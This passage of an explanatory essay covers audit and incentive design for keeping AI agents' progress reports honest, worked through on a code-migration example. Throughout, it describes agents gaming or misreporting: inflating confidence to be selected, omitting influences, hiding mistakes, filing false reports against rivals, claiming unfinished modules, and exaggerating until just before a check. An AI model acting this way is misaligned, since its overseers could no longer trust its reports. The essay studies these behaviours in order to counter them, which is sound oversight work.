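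When models played repeated rounds and got feedback on their scores, proportional auditing led to more omissions and less accurate ratings. The difference was clearer in the two strongest models, where it appeared early in a 20-round game. Current models seem poor at working out the best response from a description, but they can move towards it with feedback, and training gives them far more feedback than 20 rounds.

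The floor also catches unintentional omissions. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had failed the maths questions in an interview while John had done well, and answered that John was good at maths. Its answer changed when the verifier changed the candidates' gender, yet it had rated gender as irrelevant. Proportional auditing would never have checked that rating, whether the model was hiding the influence or unaware of it.

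An overseer can still use reports to choose what to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers rules with a separate audit probability for each possible report. In the migration, the agent gets credit for claiming that a module is finished, so the overseer should check such claims often. The agent gets no credit for admitting a fault, and extra scrutiny of those admissions would only teach it to stop reporting faults.

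### When a report also wins resources

Scoring reports for accuracy may not prevent exaggeration if a flattering report brings an immediate benefit. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents in which a coordinator uses only the most confident agents' work. Suppose an agent would be selected if it raised its stated confidence by *d*, and selection is worth *b*. If the accuracy score subtracts *ηd²* for the exaggeration, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever *b* exceeds *ηd²*. An agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny *d*, so no finite *η* deters every exaggeration.

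Language models behaved much as this predicts. When only selection counted, they raised their stated confidence by 21.8 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96 percent of those that could cross the cutoff did. Adding an accuracy score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52 percent still crossed.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the value of selection from the agent's payoff, fix the audit rate before the reports arrive, and divide each audited score by that rate. If the overseer checks one report in five, each checked report's score is multiplied by five. This keeps the average incentive the same but makes the agent's payoff depend more on luck.

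### When nobody can verify the progress

Some progress can't be inspected when it is reported. For example, an agent may say that it has found a design that will make the remaining modules easy, and the overseer may be unable to check this until the modules work. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs in a row. Only the agent sees the first, but everyone sees the second, which completes the project. The agent can also secretly divert the funding to its own use instead of working.

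If a project has a single deadline, an agent that is still waiting for its first breakthrough near the deadline gives up and diverts the remaining funds. The overseer could cancel the project earlier unless the agent reports progress, but then every agent would report progress, even if it had made none.

The best contract has a soft deadline, before which the agent doesn't need to report anything. At the deadline, the overseer asks whether the first breakthrough has happened. If the agent says yes, it gets a short, fixed time to finish. If it says no, it can continue, but the overseer may cancel the project at any moment, with a constant probability. If the agent reports the breakthrough before the project is cancelled, it gets the same short time to finish.

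Suppose each breakthrough takes three days of work on average, funding costs 1 a day, a diverted day is worth 1 to the agent, and the finished project is worth 30. The soft deadline then comes at about day 6, and an agent that reports progress gets four more days. If the agent doesn't report progress, the overseer cancels with a probability of about 22 percent a day.

With these numbers, an agent without the breakthrough gains nothing by claiming to have it. The lie would let it divert four days of funding, but probation also lasts four days on average. An agent with the breakthrough prefers to report it, because it then has a 73 percent chance of finishing within four days. If it doesn't report it, it has only a 57 percent chance of finishing before a random cancellation.

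Green and Taylor also find that the overseer benefits from making progress reports slightly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork, even if a false report takes no more effort than a true one. An agent that lies at the soft deadline always has to do the paperwork, whereas an agent that makes real progress often finishes before it has to report. At the electronics company Ford and Sterman studied, engineers had to do paperwork when they admitted faults. An overseer should instead ask for extra documentation with claims of success.

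It also helps to make the first stage moderately harder than the second. In the migration, the agent could start with the library all the modules share.

The contract relies on the overseer being willing to cancel a project at random, which may be hard to believe. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a late setback should lead to a lottery between cancellation and an extension, but a sponsor who can't commit to the lottery grants more time. The original contract also assumes that the agent wants the diverted funds. If an AI agent has no use for spare computing time, its false reports have some other cause, and the contract's deadlines may not prevent them. The overseer doesn't need the deadlines when a log can show whether a report is true.

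### Reports that stay the same

An agent may also keep quiet about good news. If it receives extra computing time because it reported that another team is blocking a module, it has a reason to keep reporting the block after the other team has removed it.

*Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2012) analyses the same problem with taxpayers. Each taxpayer starts with a low income and moves permanently to a high one at a random date, but can hide the change to avoid tax. In the best scheme, the tax authority doesn't audit anyone until they have reported a low income for a set time. It then audits at random, at a constant rate. If an audit confirms the low income, the taxpayer gets better terms and another audit-free period. The authority never audits anyone who reports a high income.

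The authority starts auditing when audits become cheaper than the alternative, which is to discourage hiding by offering worse terms the longer someone reports a low income. At first this costs the authority almost nothing, but the terms increasingly hurt people whose income really is low, and compensating them costs more and more, while the cost of an audit stays the same. Everyone reports honestly under this scheme, so suspicion doesn't trigger the audits. Ravikumar and Zhang find that audits become more frequent when they are cheaper or when the two incomes are further apart.

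The overseer of the migration could similarly reduce the extra computing time each day and start random checks on the third day. The reduction is essential because if the overseer copied only the audit-free period, the agent could lie safely for two days.

An unexplained absence of checks works differently from a promised one. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit often. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the inspector is constrained and can audit on only 5 percent of days, and otherwise it audits on 30 percent. The firm at first expects an audit on 25 percent of days. After ten days without one, it is 84 percent sure that the inspector is constrained, and it expects an audit on only 9 percent of days.

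The firm may then start to break the rules even if the inspector is trying as hard as it can. An audit that finds nothing discourages this, because it shows that the inspector can act. An overseer should therefore let the agent see that checks take place, including those that find no problems.

### Why one forecast can be better than a series

*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) shows why an overseer deciding whether to keep an agent can make a mistake by judging all its forecasts together. In the paper's model, a forecaster receives a new signal in each period about which of two outcomes will happen. Good forecasters get more accurate signals than poor ones, but both kinds want the job.

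A good forecaster's signals agree with one another more often, so consistency would be useful evidence if the overseer could see the signals. But the overseer sees only the reports, and any forecaster can make those consistent. Suppose the overseer keeps only agents whose forecasts on day 2 and day 6 both turn out right. An agent that changes its forecast is then certain to fail, so it repeats the first one whatever it has learned.

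Deb and colleagues prove that, among rules without randomness, the best one judges a single forecast on a chosen date and ignores the rest. The forecaster then does best by naming the outcome it thinks more likely. The best date may come well before the outcome. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80 percent of the time and a poor one's 60 percent, and each follows the majority of its signals:

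| Signals received | Good forecaster is right | Poor forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| 25 | 100% | 85% | 15 points |

A very late forecast is weak evidence of ability, because by then even a poor forecaster has learned the answer. In this example, the overseer should judge the forecast made after five signals.

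This works even if the overseer can't make binding promises. But the result requires an outcome with only two possible values, so the overseer should ask whether at least 80 modules will work, not how many will. When there are many periods, a rule that hires with different probabilities can do better.

The result also limits how an overseer can use the tests for predictable revisions described earlier. The tests can help the overseer find problems, but if the overseer used them to decide which agents to keep, agents could learn to produce series of forecasts that pass.

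### What a correction should cost

If every revision brings a penalty, agents withhold corrections, as the earlier models showed. But if corrections carry no penalty until the check, an agent can exaggerate early, benefit from it, and correct the report just before the check.

Suppose the agent claims on day 4 that it has finished 60 modules, when its log lists 50. It gains 0.2 a day for each falsely claimed module and plans to correct the claim on day 9. The table compares this claim with an honest mistake of the same size that the agent corrects after three days.

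| Rule | Most the agent can gain by claiming 10 false modules | Charge for the honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections are free until the check | 10 | 0 |
| Every correction costs 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Corrections are free for two days, then cost 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Each false module costs 0.3 a day | Nothing | 9 |
| Each daily report costs 0.05 times its squared error | Nothing | 15 |

The correction window means an agent can gain from exaggerating for at most two days. But an agent that discovers a mistake on the third day faces the full penalty, so it may do better to hide the mistake and hope nobody finds it.

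A daily penalty avoids this if it applies whether or not the agent confesses. The agent then can't avoid the penalty for past days, but it can stop the total from growing by correcting the claim. If the overseer penalized only agents that confess, each passing day would give them more reason not to. The overseer therefore has to look for uncorrected claims too. If it examines only a quarter of them, the penalty for a false claim it finds itself should be four times the penalty for one the agent corrects.

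The overseer can easily reduce the penalty for honest mistakes by counting only from when the log first contradicts the claim. An agent that corrects the claim as soon as the evidence appears is then not penalized.

Forecasts need a different rule, because even honest ones can miss. It makes sense to score every forecast once the final count is known. Suppose the agent forecasts a final count of 95 on day 2, expects 78 by day 6, and the actual count is 70. Repeating 95 on day 6 adds a penalty of 31.25, while reporting 78 adds 3.2. The day-2 forecast gets a penalty of 31.25 either way, so the agent gains nothing by sticking to it.

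This is consistent with Deb and colleagues' result, because their overseer can only hire or reject, while a developer can give a separate training reward for each forecast. But with a gain of 0.2 per module, the agent still does best by reporting two modules too many.

Patterns across projects help to separate mistakes from abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let simulated AI agents report one another for breaking rules, and some filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Penalties based on single reports couldn't distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. A system that tracked each agent's reliability over time and increased penalties for repeated false reports wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule did, while removing the same share of bad ones. Similarly, an overseer could look for agents whose mistakes always make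 them look better and whose corrections always come just after a funding decision.

### A plan for the migration

The overseer first has to define a finished module, or the agent can sincerely count work that the overseer would reject. A module could count as finished if:

- its code is in a saved copy of the project that the agent submits with its report
- it passes tests that the agent can't edit
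- it gives the same results as the old module on 50 real inputs
- it contains no placeholders for missing code.

The saved copy lets the overseer announce inspection dates without giving the agent a chance to tidy up old work.

| Statement | How the overseer checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| "60 modules pass their tests" | Reruns the tests on the saved copy | At once |
| "I reviewed every file" | Compares the claim with the files opened in the log | At once |
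| "These 60 modules are finished" | Opens a random sample by hand | Days 5 and 10 |
| "65 modules will work on day 5" | Counts the working modules | Day 5 |
| "At least 80 modules will work on day 10" | Counts the working modules | Day 10 |

The checks in the top two rows can run automatically on every report. The overseer needs the sample because a module can pass every test and still contain a placeholder or a fault that the tests don't cover.

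Suppose the agent claims 60 finished modules on day 5, and 10 of them are not finished. The first module the overseer opens is sound with probability 50/60, the next with probability 49/59, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance that the sample misses every false claim. If the overseer recognises each unfinished module that it opens, the chance of finding at least one is:

| Modules opened | 1 false claim | 3 false claims | 6 false claims | 10 false claims |
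|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 42% | 61% |
| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% | 86% |
| 15 | 25% | 59% | 84% | 96% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 99% |

Checking fifteen modules is reasonable because it catches an overstatement of six modules more than 80 percent of the time. A single false claim goes undetected 75 percent of the time, so the penalty must be at least three times the gain to deter it. The overseer should draw the sample only after receiving the saved copy, so that the agent can't know which modules to perfect.

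The overseer should also open four of the 40 modules that the agent hasn't claimed as finished, and the agent's reports can't reduce that number. If the agent has damaged five of those modules without mentioning it, four inspections have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one. When the agent does report damage, the overseer should offer help rather than inspect a larger sample.

The extra computing time for modules that the agent reports as blocked shrinks daily, and random checks of those modules start on the third day. The overseer announces in advance which forecast will count towards the agent's next assignment. A sensible first choice is the day 5 forecast of whether at least 80 modules will work, and the overseer can use records from past projects to check whether a forecast from another date better distinguishes good agents from poor ones.

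Checking a sample of 15 of the 60 modules is a much better way to detect an overstatement than to measure it. If 2 of the 15 are unfinished, the best estimate is that 8 of the 60 are, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. The overseer should then open the other 45 before deciding how far behind the project is.
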